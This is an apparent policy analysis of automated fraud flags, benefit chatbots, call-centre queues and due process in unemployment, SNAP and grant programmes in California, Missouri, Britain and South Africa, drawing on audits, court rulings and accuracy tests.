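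A response rate can still be useful evidence about a large group of claims. In 2022 EDD asked about 159,000 disability claimants to verify themselves through ID.me, after an identity thief had misused the licences of the medical providers named on their claims. Only 6 per cent did. EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance Updates* takes the low response rate as confirmation that most of the claims were probably fraudulent. The conclusion is plausible, mainly because the misused licences were separate evidence of fraud.

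The share of these claims that were legitimate depends on how often honest people respond. Suppose thieves never respond. If 60 per cent of honest people do, a 6 per cent response rate means that 10 per cent of the claims were legitimate. If only 20 per cent of honest people respond, 30 per cent were legitimate. EDD could estimate the honest response rate by sending the same request to a sample of people whose identities it had already confirmed. This would help it estimate how many claims were legitimate, but it still couldn't tell which of the claimants who didn't respond were thieves.

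### The defence of the suspensions

Nancy Farias, who became EDD's director in early 2022, told legislators that February that the state had stopped $120 billion in attempted fraud over two years. She thought everyone had underestimated identity theft and that it was "a little bit dangerous" to call the fraud over, according to KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022). Chas Alamo of the Legislative Analyst's Office replied that nearly all the fraud had come through a temporary federal programme that no longer existed. He opposed the new anti-fraud contracts because they might delay payments to eligible workers. Assembly member Jim Cooper favoured keeping the contracts, arguing that extraordinary times justified them.

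Farias had a strong case for acting quickly in December 2020, because every week of delay meant more payments to thieves and the state could recover little of that money. The Legislative Analyst's Office would have preferred EDD to warn people and give them 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their benefits. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims had been fraudulent and still drawing the average regular benefit of about $330 a week, four weeks of notice would have cost roughly $660 million. The real cost would probably have been lower, because many of those claims had already run out. Withholding three weeks of that benefit from 600,000 legitimate claimants would have kept about $594 million from people who were out of work.

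Instead of treating all 1.1 million people alike, EDD could have stopped the highest-scoring claims immediately and given everyone else notice. This would have protected most honest claimants if the scores ranked claims accurately by risk, but the state has published no evidence on whether they did.

Thomson Reuters argued that states were under enormous pressure, had limited resources and antiquated technology, and were often losing to criminals. It said its tool was analysing more than 30 per cent of all US unemployment claims. According to Government Technology's *Pondera Playing Key Role in EDD's Fight Against Fraud*, the company also claimed that California had used the technology to prevent $60 billion in fraudulent claims. EDD's own total for the tool is about $10.5 billion for 2020 and 2021 combined. The company may have counted attempted fraud at its full potential value, but neither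 organisation has published a calculation that would explain the difference.

### What California's assessments measured

The auditor found in January 2021 that EDD did not monitor or assess whether its fraud tools worked. A state law then required annual reports on the tools' effectiveness, beginning in 2023. The consulting firm Accenture helped EDD with the assessments.

For the 2022 report, EDD checked the Thomson Reuters tool for eight features common in the industry, such as risk scores, data matching and street-level views of claimants' addresses, and found all eight. Such a checklist is useful for comparing products, but a tool with all eight features can still flag the wrong people.

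EDD also described a better test, which compares the tool's flags with the department's final decision on each claim. The results form a confusion matrix, like the table above for 10 million claims, from which anyone can calculate the false positive rate. EDD said it had reviewed the tool's performance on two groups of claimants and found that the tool met needs that other processes did not, but its account of the review gives no error rates. EDD's 2023 assessment relied on the same review, using data from no later than 5 January 2022.

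If EDD's final decisions counted people who had not responded as fraudulent, even a complete matrix would show a flag on an honest person who never opened the message as a success. To avoid this, the department would have to keep unresolved claims in a separate category or investigate a sample of them.

What the reports do give is the number of fraudulent claims that EDD believes the tool prevented:

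| Period | Claims "prevented" | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 703,378 | $6.1 billion |
| 2021 | 247,220 | $4.4 billion |
| 2022 | 50,725 | $126 million |
| January to November 2023 | 21,837 | $62 million |
| January to September 2024 | 5,526 | $19 million |

The 2020 figure is hard to reconcile with the suspensions. EDD introduced the tool in December 2020, and at most 500,000 of the 1.1 million flags could have been right. The reports do not explain the discrepancy, but the 2020 figure may include other claims that the tool stopped. It is also close to the 691,000 people who had not proved their identity by mid-February 2021, so EDD may have counted some people who later turned out to be legitimate.

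The later decline fits Alamo's argument that the main danger ended with the federal programme. Changes to the tool may also have contributed. In January 2022, a year after the suspensions, EDD and Thomson Reuters adjusted the tool's rules so that fewer legitimate claimants would be affected. EDD did not publish how many fewer were affected.

EDD uses the same product more cautiously in its disability programme. Staff there review the claimants and medical providers that the tool flags before deciding whether to act, and they reviewed 5,149 in the first nine months of 2024, according to EDD. The 1.1 million flags of December 2020 were too many for people to check, which was a good reason to raise the threshold or work through the claims in batches.

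In 2026 EDD stated that no automated system makes final eligibility decisions without human oversight. The promise is welcome but would not necessarily prevent another mass suspension, because in 2020 the department could have described stopping a payment as a temporary step before the final decision. Human review would help claimants most if it happened before their payments stopped.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

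The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and an advance is a loan to cover that gap. The model is trained on past cases and flags requests that look risky. A caseworker then reviews the flagged requests and decides whether to pay. A wrong flag can still delay money that someone needs urgently.

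The department also tested whether the model affected some groups more than others, which California's published assessments did not do for the Thomson Reuters tool. Its February 2024 fairness analysis compared how often the model flagged people in each group with what caseworkers later found. It reported a "statistically significant outcome disparity", with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion.

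The department concluded that using the model was still reasonable because a person made the final decision. That is a fair point if caseworkers regularly reject bad flags, but they may trust the model too much. Even a caseworker who clears every honest applicant cannot undo the extra delay for groups the model flags more often. The comparison also depends on caseworkers' findings being right. If they are more suspicious of some groups, their decisions can make a biased model look fair.

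The department released the analysis under freedom of information law in late 2024 and blacked out details that it thought could help fraudsters. So outsiders could see that the model treated groups differently, but not how large the differences were or which groups it treated worse.

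## Answering claimants with chatbots

People have questions before they apply for a benefit, and more if a payment stops. In 2020, states launched chatbots to answer routine questions. The chatbots did not decide claims, but a person who got a bad answer might never file a claim.

### How the 2020 chatbots worked

Most of these chatbots offered menus that led to prepared replies, but many also accepted typed questions. The Texas Workforce Commission, which runs the state's unemployment insurance, had one called Larry. According to The Texas Tribune, Larry used language software to choose the staff-written answer that best fitted the claimant's wording. "Where is my money?" and "How do I request payment?" could therefore lead to the same answer.

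If the software finds no good match, it can ask the claimant to rephrase, suggest similar questions or hand the conversation to a person. Larry let people queue for a callback. In *Chatbots*, a guide for unemployment agencies from the non-profit U.S. Digital Response, Levitz (2020) recommended leading people through set questions. She advised agencies to handle 15 to 20 questions very well and give clear directions for everything else.

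A chatbot with stored answers can choose the wrong one, or one that matches the question but is out of date. It can't invent a rule, because staff wrote every answer and could read them all before launch.

A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose a new reply to each question, often drawing on the agency's web pages or handbook. It handles unusual wording better and can apply a rule to the claimant's own earnings and dates. But nobody can read all its answers in advance, and it may state a rule that the agency never made. It may also break the US Labor Department's rule that only civil servants may advise particular claimants about their eligibility. Ho and colleagues think Indiana's generative chatbot gave such advice.

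### Launched within days

Texas announced a chatbot named Larry on 1 April 2020. Agency staff, the consulting firm Accenture and Amazon Web Services had built it in four days, according to NASWA, the association of state workforce agencies. At first it covered only the 20 most common questions about unemployment insurance. RTInsights' *States Deploy Chatbots to Meet COVID Demands* reported that Missouri built a chatbot in a week and expected to produce later ones in less than 24 hours.

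In Illinois, Google and state technology staff studied the unemployment website's traffic to see what people were looking for, then collected the correct answers. They trained the chatbot for two weeks and put it online on 16 April. It received 3.2 million inquiries in its first two weeks, according to Route Fifty. A telephone version followed on 28 April. Colorado bought a similar Google product that July for $680,000 (Rubino, 2020, *Colorado Enlists 'Virtual Agent' to Answer Unemployment Queries*).

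Nearly three-quarters of states had a chatbot by mid-2020, according to NASCIO (2020), the association of state chief information officers. Route Fifty's *States enlist chatbots for pandemic response* reports that only about half of states had one on their unemployment website.

Four days is a defensible schedule for twenty stored answers, since an experienced adjudicator could check them all in an afternoon. It is harder to find out later which questions the software misreads, and to update the answers each time Congress changes a programme. Generative chatbots have taken longer to build; North Carolina's unemployment agency launched one in just over four months, according to its supplier, AWS.

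### What agencies counted

The Illinois Department of Employment Security reported its chatbot's results in a technology award entry, *AI Chatbot & Telephony Agent*. The department counted 6.5 million conversations on its website. It equated the chatbot with 4,000 extra agents working for a year and estimated a saving of $140 million compared with hiring contractors. Elsewhere in the entry, it estimated the saving at $100 million a year.

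The larger estimate works out to $35,000 per hypothetical agent. Illinois saved that money only if it would otherwise have hired 4,000 people, and officials mentioned no such plan. The comparison also assumes that a chatbot conversation helped a claimant as much as a call with a trained agent. A claimant who tried three wordings of a question, gave up and joined the telephone queue would still have counted toward the total.

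Texas has similar figures for its chatbot, Larry, which had answered 4.8 million questions from 1.2 million people by mid-2020. That is an average of four each, but the total doesn't show how often people were repeating the same question. By March 2023 the count had passed 21 million. The Texas Workforce Commission's *AI in the Workplace* (2024) reports that "I need to talk to someone" was the most common typed message, at 17 per cent.

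Some states also published accuracy rates. Illinois claimed more than 90 per cent for "identifying the correct request and surfacing a proper answer", and Georgia said its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 per cent of the time. These rates mainly measure how well the software matched questions to stored replies, and don't show whether the replies were up to date or whether claimants could act on them. Even if Illinois's figure was accurate, a 10 per cent failure rate would have meant about 320,000 badly handled questions there in the first two weeks.

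A fall in telephone calls is also weak evidence that a chatbot works. Many states introduced chatbots near the peak of claims, when calls were likely to fall anyway, and some callers may have given up. A steady number of calls doesn't show that a chatbot failed, either. Ho and colleagues imagine 15,000 people with questions, of whom only 10,000 telephone. A good chatbot might help the other 5,000 and leave the number of calls unchanged.

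An agency also can't rely on users' impressions to judge whether a chatbot works. In an experiment by Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, people using a chatbot took slightly longer to find information, but the task felt easier and their trust in AI rose. Awards aren't reliable evidence either. New York's labour department won one for its chatbot, which later failed all three questions in an independent test.

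### Three questions for 25 chatbots

To run that test, Ho and colleagues searched state websites and found chatbots in 25 states. They asked each one the same three questions, from easy to hard, and counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question directly or linked to a page that did. The totals below are theirs, and the split by type is derived from their state-by-state results.

| Question | Helpful, all 25 | Helpful, 5 generative | Helpful, 20 others |
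|---|---|---|---|
| How to file for unemployment insurance | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Which documents a claimant needs | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Whether someone who quit over health problems can qualify | 6 | 5 | 1 |

For the hardest question, the researchers wanted the chatbot to explain that the answer depends on the case and to link to the rules. Most of the chatbots with stored answers gave general information about eligibility or failed to recognize the question.

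New Jersey answered the question about documents by saying that pandemic benefits, including PUA, "were discontinued as of Sept. 4". Those programmes had ended in 2021, and this round of tests took place in 2025. The statement was true but irrelevant, and a newly unemployed worker could have taken it to mean that no benefits were left. Massachusetts answered the same question with directions for people the state had overpaid. Colorado's reply about quitting for health reasons included a warning that leaving work just to collect benefits is fraud and can bring criminal penalties, which might deter someone with a valid claim.

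The test was somewhat unfair to a few states. Texas connected the researchers to a live agent as soon as they asked about unemployment insurance, which many claimants would prefer to any automated answer. The researchers also typed their questions, but some of the failing chatbots worked mainly through buttons and might have done better with a person who clicked. The test did not measure how accurate the chatbots were in 2020, but it shows that five years after the rush, many states still had a chatbot that could not explain how to apply.

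### A harder test for generative chatbots

The chatbots in Florida, Indiana, Michigan, Mississippi and South Dakota appeared to use generative AI. The researchers gave these five a longer set of questions, which included sums, dates and a false claim about the law. The table counts the ten questions listed in the article's appendix, although the article's text mentions eleven.

| State | Correct | Wrong | Could not be verified | No answer |
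|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florida | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The chatbots did well on questions that seem to need judgement. When the researchers insisted that anyone unhappy at work could quit and still collect benefits, none of the five agreed. Florida's replied, "Thank you. What else can I help you with today?", and the other four explained the real rules.

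The chatbots did worse with numbers. Florida requires a claimant's total earnings to be at least one and a half times their earnings in their best quarter. For a worker who earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in the best quarter, the chatbot stated the rule correctly but concluded that $7,000 was not enough, although the threshold was $4,500.

Michigan's chatbot got the base period wrong. This is the year of past wages that a state uses to decide whether someone earned enough, normally the first four of the last five completed quarters. For a claim in early 2020, it ran from October 2018 to September 2019, but the chatbot gave the calendar year 2019. A person who had earned most of their money in late 2018 would have thought those wages did not count. South Dakota's chatbot gave one base period that ran for months after the person had lost their job, which is impossible.

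Errors like Florida's do more harm than errors in the claimant's favour. Mississippi's chatbot made the earnings test sound easier to meet than it was, which might lead someone to apply and be refused. A worker who believed Florida's answer could give up a benefit worth thousands of dollars.

Ten questions are too few to rank the states, and the answers can change when an agency updates its software or documents. Indiana's chatbot misstated the state's earnings rule when the researchers first tried it in August 2024 but got it right in the later test. Still, the generative chatbots were clearly more useful than most of those with stored answers, though they are also harder to supervise. A claimant can see that "I'm sorry, I didn't quite get that" is a failure but cannot easily spot a wrong threshold in a fluent paragraph, and may give the chatbot a good rating despite the error.

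### Wrongful denials that nobody records

If the Florida worker reads the chatbot's answer and doesn't apply, the state has no claim to deny or review, so the worker gets no notice and has nothing to appeal. The same is true of people who fail an identity check before they can apply. The federal accuracy audits also miss the chatbot's mistake because they sample only paid and denied claims.

Bad advice can also harm someone who does apply. If a chatbot leaves a document off its list of what to submit and the agency later refuses the claim because that document is missing, the file will show a procedural denial that looks like the claimant's fault. A reviewer would discover the real cause only if the agency had kept the conversation and linked it to the claim.

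American courts generally refuse to hold the government to an employee's mistaken advice, even when a person relied on it and lost money. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled against a woman who had not applied for a Social Security benefit because an official wrongly told her she was ineligible. Courts usually reason that public money should not depend on an official's error and that Congress, not the courts, decides how to spend it. One federal appeals court made an exception in a 1997 tax case, but other courts have rarely followed it.

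Ho and colleagues knew of no American case that applied these principles to a government chatbot, but they expect a claimant would lose. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, so a company may have to pay for an error that would cost an American agency nothing.

Agencies can fairly reply that their staff make mistakes too. The newest employees often answer the telephones, and the lines usually close by late afternoon. For a simple question at midnight, an imperfect chatbot is probably better than no answer. For questions about eligibility, though, the agency can always safely tell claimants to apply, report the facts honestly, and let the state decide. An unnecessary application takes some of the claimant's time and gives staff another claim to process, but it produces a decision that the claimant can challenge.

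### New York City's chatbot

In October 2023, without the excuse of an emergency, New York City Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched a generative chatbot to help business owners understand city rules. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

Reporters tested New York City's AI chatbot in 2024. It told businesses that they could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and suggested that landlords could reject tenants with federal rent vouchers, all of which was illegal. It also could not give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

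The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Adams admitted the chatbot had problems but kept it online, arguing that it needed real-world use to improve. The city corrected some answers, limited the questions it would take and warned people not to treat its replies as legal advice. The warning was honest, but it gave business owners little reason to use a service meant to explain the law.

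His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among his budget cuts. A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting it to save money. The city had removed it by 4 February, nearly two years after the first reports of its errors. A few dozen test questions before launch would probably have exposed the faults that reporters found. In October 2026 the city proposed requiring businesses to disclose their customer service chatbots, offer a person instead and avoid incorrect answers (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

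### How the IRS checks its telephone answers

The IRS has faced the same problem for half a century. It began answering tax questions by telephone in 1974, and within a few years Congress asked GAO whether the answers were right. GAO staff called as ordinary taxpayers, asked questions they knew the answers to, and scored the replies. In a small early test, 87 per cent of the replies were correct.

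Later tests were larger and found higher error rates. GAO placed 1,574 anonymous calls in 1987 and judged 21 per cent of the answers incorrect, according to its *Tax Administration* (1987). Ho and colleagues cite the same report for a rate of 38 per cent, presumably because they include incomplete answers. In 1988 GAO reported an error rate of 36 per cent. Staff had most trouble when they had to question the caller before answering or when the law had recently changed, according to GAO's *IRS Correspondence With Taxpayers and Its Telephone Assistance Program*, and unemployment agencies faced both difficulties in 2020.

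The IRS objected to GAO's methods and set up its own programme of test calls in 1988. The two agencies then argued over scoring. In March 1989 the IRS reported an error rate of 30.8 per cent, based on only 29 of its 62 test questions. It also wanted to count as correct some answers that GAO considered incomplete and potentially misleading, according to GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989). GAO later confirmed that the 1989 survey was reliable. The dispute was useful because it forced the IRS to define publicly what counted as a correct answer.

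The IRS also tried software that showed staff which questions to ask a caller. Its 1989 pilot suggested a 21 per cent improvement in accuracy, but GAO pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused to pay for more of it without further testing. In 2020, states made their chatbots available to millions of people without having to pass any comparable test.

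Today the IRS records calls and reviews a random sample. Reviewers score accuracy, procedure, professionalism and timeliness, and assess questions about tax law separately from questions about a person's account. In 2023 they found about nine in ten answers correct in each group. Service can still be poor when answers are accurate. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 per cent, but callers were waiting longer and fewer got through. ImproveIRS (2026) notes that the National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog within the IRS, still lists inaccurate measurement of telephone service among the agency's serious problems. MeriTalk reports that 80 per cent of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful.

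The Labor Department doesn't require states to check the accuracy of the answers given on their unemployment phone lines, so nobody knows whether a chatbot gives better or worse advice than the staff. Ho and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of the staff's answers first, then trying the chatbot on a small group and reviewing a random sample of its replies. The agency should compare answers to questions of similar difficulty, since people may take simple questions to the chatbot and save difficult ones for a person. It should also find out whether users went on to apply and whether the state approved their applications.

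A basic check of a chatbot's accuracy takes little staff time. Illinois's chatbot received about 140,000 questions a day in 2020. A random sample of 1,000 replies would have been enough to estimate an error rate of around 10 per cent to within two percentage points. At two minutes a reply, one experienced adjudicator could have reviewed them in a week.

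## Stopping payments, giving notice and correcting wrong denials

The US Constitution limits how a state may stop a benefit it has already approved. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has treated benefits as property when people who qualify are legally entitled to them.

### The legal minimum

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare recipients in New York City who could get a full hearing only after the city had cut off their payments. The court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person without welfare may have nothing to live on during the dispute. The city had to give its reasons in advance, let recipients speak, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, and provide an impartial decision-maker.

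Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* set a more flexible test. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits. He could respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards, and the court held that this was enough. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, the evidence was mostly medical documents, and he would receive back pay if he won. To decide how much procedure a case requires, courts now weigh three factors:

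- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take the benefit away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Unemployment insurance falls between the two cases. Recipients do not have to be poor, but they have just lost their wages. Federal law requires states to pay the benefits "when due". In a 1971 case against California, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not suspend a worker's benefits just because the employer had appealed.

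California's suspension of 1.1 million claims in December 2020 shows how the three factors apply to an automated hold. Claimants stood to lose several weeks of income. The risk of error was high, and warning claimants before stopping payments would have prevented much of the harm. The state's interest was also strong, because it could rarely recover money from identity thieves. That interest could justify an immediate hold on a claim in a dead person's name, followed by a quick review. It is a weaker justification for holding a claim based on a flag that is wrong more often than right.

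Nobody can apply the second factor properly without knowing the error rate. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that a state probably violates due process if it adopts AI for benefit decisions without evaluating it. Courts have yet to settle this question, but the argument fits the test well.

The law is less settled for people who have applied for benefits but not yet received any, because *Goldberg* and *Eldridge* were both about existing recipients. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a 2024 ruling on food assistance, a federal judge in the Western District of Missouri noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had extended due process protection to applicants.

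### Hold the payment or keep paying

An agency that has flagged a claim can hold payment until the claimant proves they are eligible, or keep paying while it checks. Suppose it flags 11,000 claims, of which 6,000 are legitimate. Each pays $400 a week, and the check takes five weeks. Withholding payment on every flagged claim keeps $12 million from eligible people and stops $10 million in fraud.

These two amounts are not directly comparable, because the 6,000 people still get their $12 million, though late, if the agency clears them and pays what it owes, while the $10 million paid on the other 5,000 claims is lost except for what the agency can recover. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a five-week delay does to someone who is owed $2,000.

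| Share of fraud recovered | Loss if the agency keeps paying | Average harm per eligible person at which the options are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1,667 |
| 23% | $7.7 million | $1,283 |
| 50% | $5 million | $833 |
| 80% | $2 million | $333 |

By May 2023, states had recovered 23 per cent of the fraudulent overpayments they had identified in the pandemic programmes. At that rate, holding payments is better if the delay causes less than $1,283 of harm on average. A claimant with savings may lose very little, but one who loses a car, and so cannot reach a new job, may lose far more than the $2,000.

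On these assumptions, the case for holding payments is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. Paying while checking could also attract more thieves once they learn that they can still collect five weeks of benefits on a flagged claim. Honest claimants who are later found ineligible may have to repay the money.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the flag is. If 90 per cent of the 11,000 claims were fraudulent, holding them would stop $19.8 million in fraud and delay only $2.2 million in legitimate payments. An agency can get closer to that ratio by dividing the claims. Suppose 2,100 of them show strong evidence of fraud, such as a bank account shared by dozens of unrelated people, and only 100 of those are legitimate. Holding just this group would stop $4 million in fraud and delay $200,000 in legitimate payments. The agency could keep paying the ordinary weekly benefit on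 the rest but hold any large backdated payment.

The example also assumes that every eligible person eventually gets the money. If a tenth of the 6,000 give up, and each had 15 weeks of benefits left, together they permanently lose $3.6 million, which adds $600 to the average harm. The case for holding payments therefore depends on how well the agency can clear eligible people, which requires staff whom claimants can reach.

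### Missouri's interview line

Missouri closed its local benefit offices in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and was still reopening them in 2023. Meanwhile, people applying for food assistance through SNAP had to complete an interview, usually by phone. A federal waiver let the state tell applicants to call in instead of giving each of them an appointment. If an applicant had not completed the interview within 30 days, the state's software automatically denied the application, even if the applicant had called repeatedly.

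Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, applied in January 2022. She paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff refused to interview her. When she phoned, a recording told her that 472 people were ahead of her, and she waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day, 692 people were ahead of her. The state denied her application in February because she had not been interviewed, although it never disputed that she was eligible. Another applicant, Denise Davis, sometimes waited two or three hours, until fewer than 100 people were ahead of her, and then heard a recording telling her to call back later.

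Several features of the phone system made this worse. For each new call to a crowded queue, the software estimated the wait and added two hours. If the total ran past closing time, it played a message and hung up. In July 2023 it turned away 64,053 interview calls this way. The system offered appointments only to callers who got into the queue, and the whole state had 15 phone appointments an hour. The state also called applicants, but most got only one call. Anyone who pressed the button to say they had no time now never got another. Davis tried the online chat twice and was told both times to phone the call centre.

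In May 2024, Judge Douglas Harpool ruled that Missouri's practice of denying SNAP applicants who had not been interviewed by day 30, whatever they had done to get an interview, was arbitrary and violated due process as well as federal food assistance and disability law. According to the ruling, more than half of the state's SNAP denials in July 2023 were for a missed interview. Elsewhere, the judge gives 50 per cent as a share of all applications in one month, which would mean more people were denied for this reason. Some of these applicants were probably ineligible or had lost interest, but nobody knows how many.

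A year later, little had changed. In March 2025, the average wait on the interview line was 50 minutes and the longest was just over six hours. The state rejected 48 per cent of applications solely for a missed interview, according to *Holmes v. Bax* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2025). Harpool ordered the state to answer 90 per cent of callers within 20 minutes and to reduce those rejections to 20 per cent of applications.

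Missouri said it lacked the money and staff, and that the judge was micromanaging. Harpool replied that the federal government paid for all the benefits and half the administration, and that the state had cut taxes while its system was failing. On appeal, the state's lawyer argued that the three individual plaintiffs now had their benefits, so they had no injury left to remedy. One of the appeal judges suggested that a narrow order, enforced with penalties for contempt, would be better than a broad one, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*.

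On 19 August 2026, the appeals court upheld part of Harpool's ruling, reversed part of it, cancelled his order and sent the case back to him. In *Holmes v. Bax*, Shepherd (2026), writing for the court, accepted that Holmes and Davis had suffered an injury that a court could remedy. But he removed Empower Missouri, an anti-hunger group, from the case because it had only spent money opposing the state's practices. More than four years after Holmes sued, Missouri's applicants had no court-ordered limit on waiting times.

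During the lawsuit, at Harpool's suggestion, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the state about just over three dozen applicants who could not get an interview, and the state promptly arranged one for each. So staff could fix individual cases when a lawyer raised them, but most applicants had no lawyer.

### Why abandoned calls come back

Call centres often plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that each caller will wait only a limited time and that anyone who hangs up won't call back. That may be nearly true for a shop's call centre. But a person who needs food assistance and faces a 30-day deadline will usually call again, which adds to later queues.

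*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models Missouri's phone lines, including these repeat calls. Some people who hang up try again within hours, others wait days, and some never return. People who reach an agent may have to call back with more documents, and successful applicants return months later to renew their benefits. The researchers fitted the model to daily records from four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023, which the state had disclosed in the lawsuit.

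One centre had 52 staff and received about 2,930 calls a day. They could answer at most about 1,280, given 22-minute calls and a nine-hour day. Only about 620 of the daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits, according to the model. Most of the rest were repeat calls and renewals, so the centre might have coped with its new applicants if it had not been so far behind.

Bringing this centre's average wait below one minute would take 194 staff according to the model and 125 according to Erlang-A. At two of the other centres, the formulas differ by less than 10 per cent. The largest gap, 85 per cent, is at a small centre whose staff could handle roughly 840 calls a day but received 228. Daw and colleagues designed their analysis for overloaded centres, so this result is not convincing.

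In an overloaded centre, making calls 10 per cent faster helps about as much as adding 10 per cent more staff, because both increase the number of calls the centre can finish. It also helps to settle more cases on the first call, since fewer people then have to phone again. The researchers considered several ways to get the wait below two minutes:

| Extra staff | Other change needed |
|---|---|
| 150 | None, by the state's own estimate |
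| 50 | Halve the length of each call |
| None | Cut the length of each call by 75%, or renew benefits yearly instead of every six months |

The combination of 50 extra staff and shorter calls is the most realistic of these, but it is still demanding. The curves are for the centre with 52 staff, so 50 more would nearly double it. Calls there would also have to fall from 22 minutes to 11, although the state tells applicants in a recording to allow 20 to 30 minutes for an interview. Collecting documents and routine answers beforehand could save some of that time. A 75 per cent cut would leave less than six minutes, which is too short for a proper interview.

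Missouri may already be using yearly renewal, which looks like the cheapest option. In the model, people renew every six months, but Shepherd describes renewal in the state as typically annual. If he is right, the model overstates both the number of renewal calls and what the state could gain by reducing them.

The records did not track individual callers, so the researchers had to assume how often people redial. Their estimates are better for comparing remedies than for predicting a particular waiting time. The estimates also do not show how many attempts one person would need to get through, which matters most to someone with a 30-day deadline.

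### South Africa's emergency grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for poor adults who had no other support. It now pays R370 a month. People apply online, and software checks their details against government databases and their bank accounts. The bank check has often excluded people because a friend or relative occasionally sent them money, according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. The software cannot distinguish wages from loans or gifts.

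The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system with statements from 79 applicants. On 23 January 2025 the Gauteng High Court (2025) ruled in their favour. The court found that the online-only application, the flawed bank and database checks, and the restrictive income test unlawfully excluded millions of eligible people (Roberts, 2026). It also ruled that the government broke the law by not paying applicants it had approved.

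The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks gave them enough help. They reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

The government's main argument is that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The Treasury also objects that the judge expected it to budget for about 18 million eligible people instead of the current 8 to 10 million, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. Paying 18 million people R370 a month would cost about R80 billion a year, so the R139 billion estimate presumably includes a larger grant.

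A state can reasonably decide that it cannot afford to pay everyone, but it should then publish a stricter rule that voters and courts can examine. If the published rule covers 18 million people and the budget covers half of them, every wrongful denial reduces the shortfall, so officials have little reason to look for errors.

The appeals do not seem to have corrected many wrong denials. The applicants told the court that 99 per cent of appeals failed, which they called a "massive red flag", according to allAfrica. That rate alone does not prove that the original decisions were wrong, because nearly all appeals would fail if most of the people appealing were ineligible, or if the appeals repeated the same database check. The government could find out which explanation is right by having officials examine a random sample of failed appeals, with each person's bank statements and explanations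 for each deposit.

### Lawsuits and repayment

In California, the Center for Workers' Rights, a legal aid group, sued EDD over payments the agency had stopped while deciding whether people were still eligible. Under a July 2021 settlement, EDD agreed to resume payments to many claimants who had already received benefits and had waited more than two weeks for a decision, without first completing its eligibility check. Claimants might have to repay the money if EDD later found them ineligible.

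In July 2022, federal regulators fined Bank of America $225 million over its handling of unemployment benefits. The bank had used its own automated fraud filter to freeze benefit accounts. The fines went to the government, but the regulators also ordered the bank to compensate cardholders.

Michigan took longer to compensate the people its MiDAS software wrongly accused of fraud. The state had seized tax refunds and wages from some of them to recover benefits it said they owed, plus penalties of up to four times that amount. By 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sued for the harm done while the state had their money, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages under the state constitution. That October, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after it stopped making the automated findings. That would be about $500 for each of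 the 40,000 people accused, although only some qualified.

Claimants may be unable to win in court even when a state clearly violates federal law. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Alaska decided only 46 per cent of ordinary SNAP applications and 25 per cent of urgent ones on time. A federal judge agreed in May 2026 that the delays broke the law but ruled, based on the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood*, that applicants had no right to sue over them. The judge also dismissed their due process claims and lifted an earlier order against the state. This account comes from *Advocates Appeal in Alaska SNAP Delay Lawsuit* (Fowler, 2026), a statement by the applicants' lawyers, who have appealed. If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, applicants will depend more on federal officials to enforce the deadlines.

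### A usable notice and a working appeal

Lawsuits are too slow to protect someone who needs this month's rent, so most corrections have to happen inside the agency. They start with the notice. A usable one might begin: "We have paused your $400 payment for the week ending 5 June. The bank account on your claim also appears on another claim." It would then tell the claimant:

- which documents would settle the question, and what to do if they don't have them
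- the deadline, and whether payments continue until then
- how to reach a person, including by appointment or at an office
- how to appeal, and how to get help because of a disability or language difficulty

An honest person can't respond to "your claim requires verification" without guessing what is wrong. Agencies may worry that naming the disputed fact helps thieves, but a notice can name it without revealing the score, the threshold or any other claimant's details.

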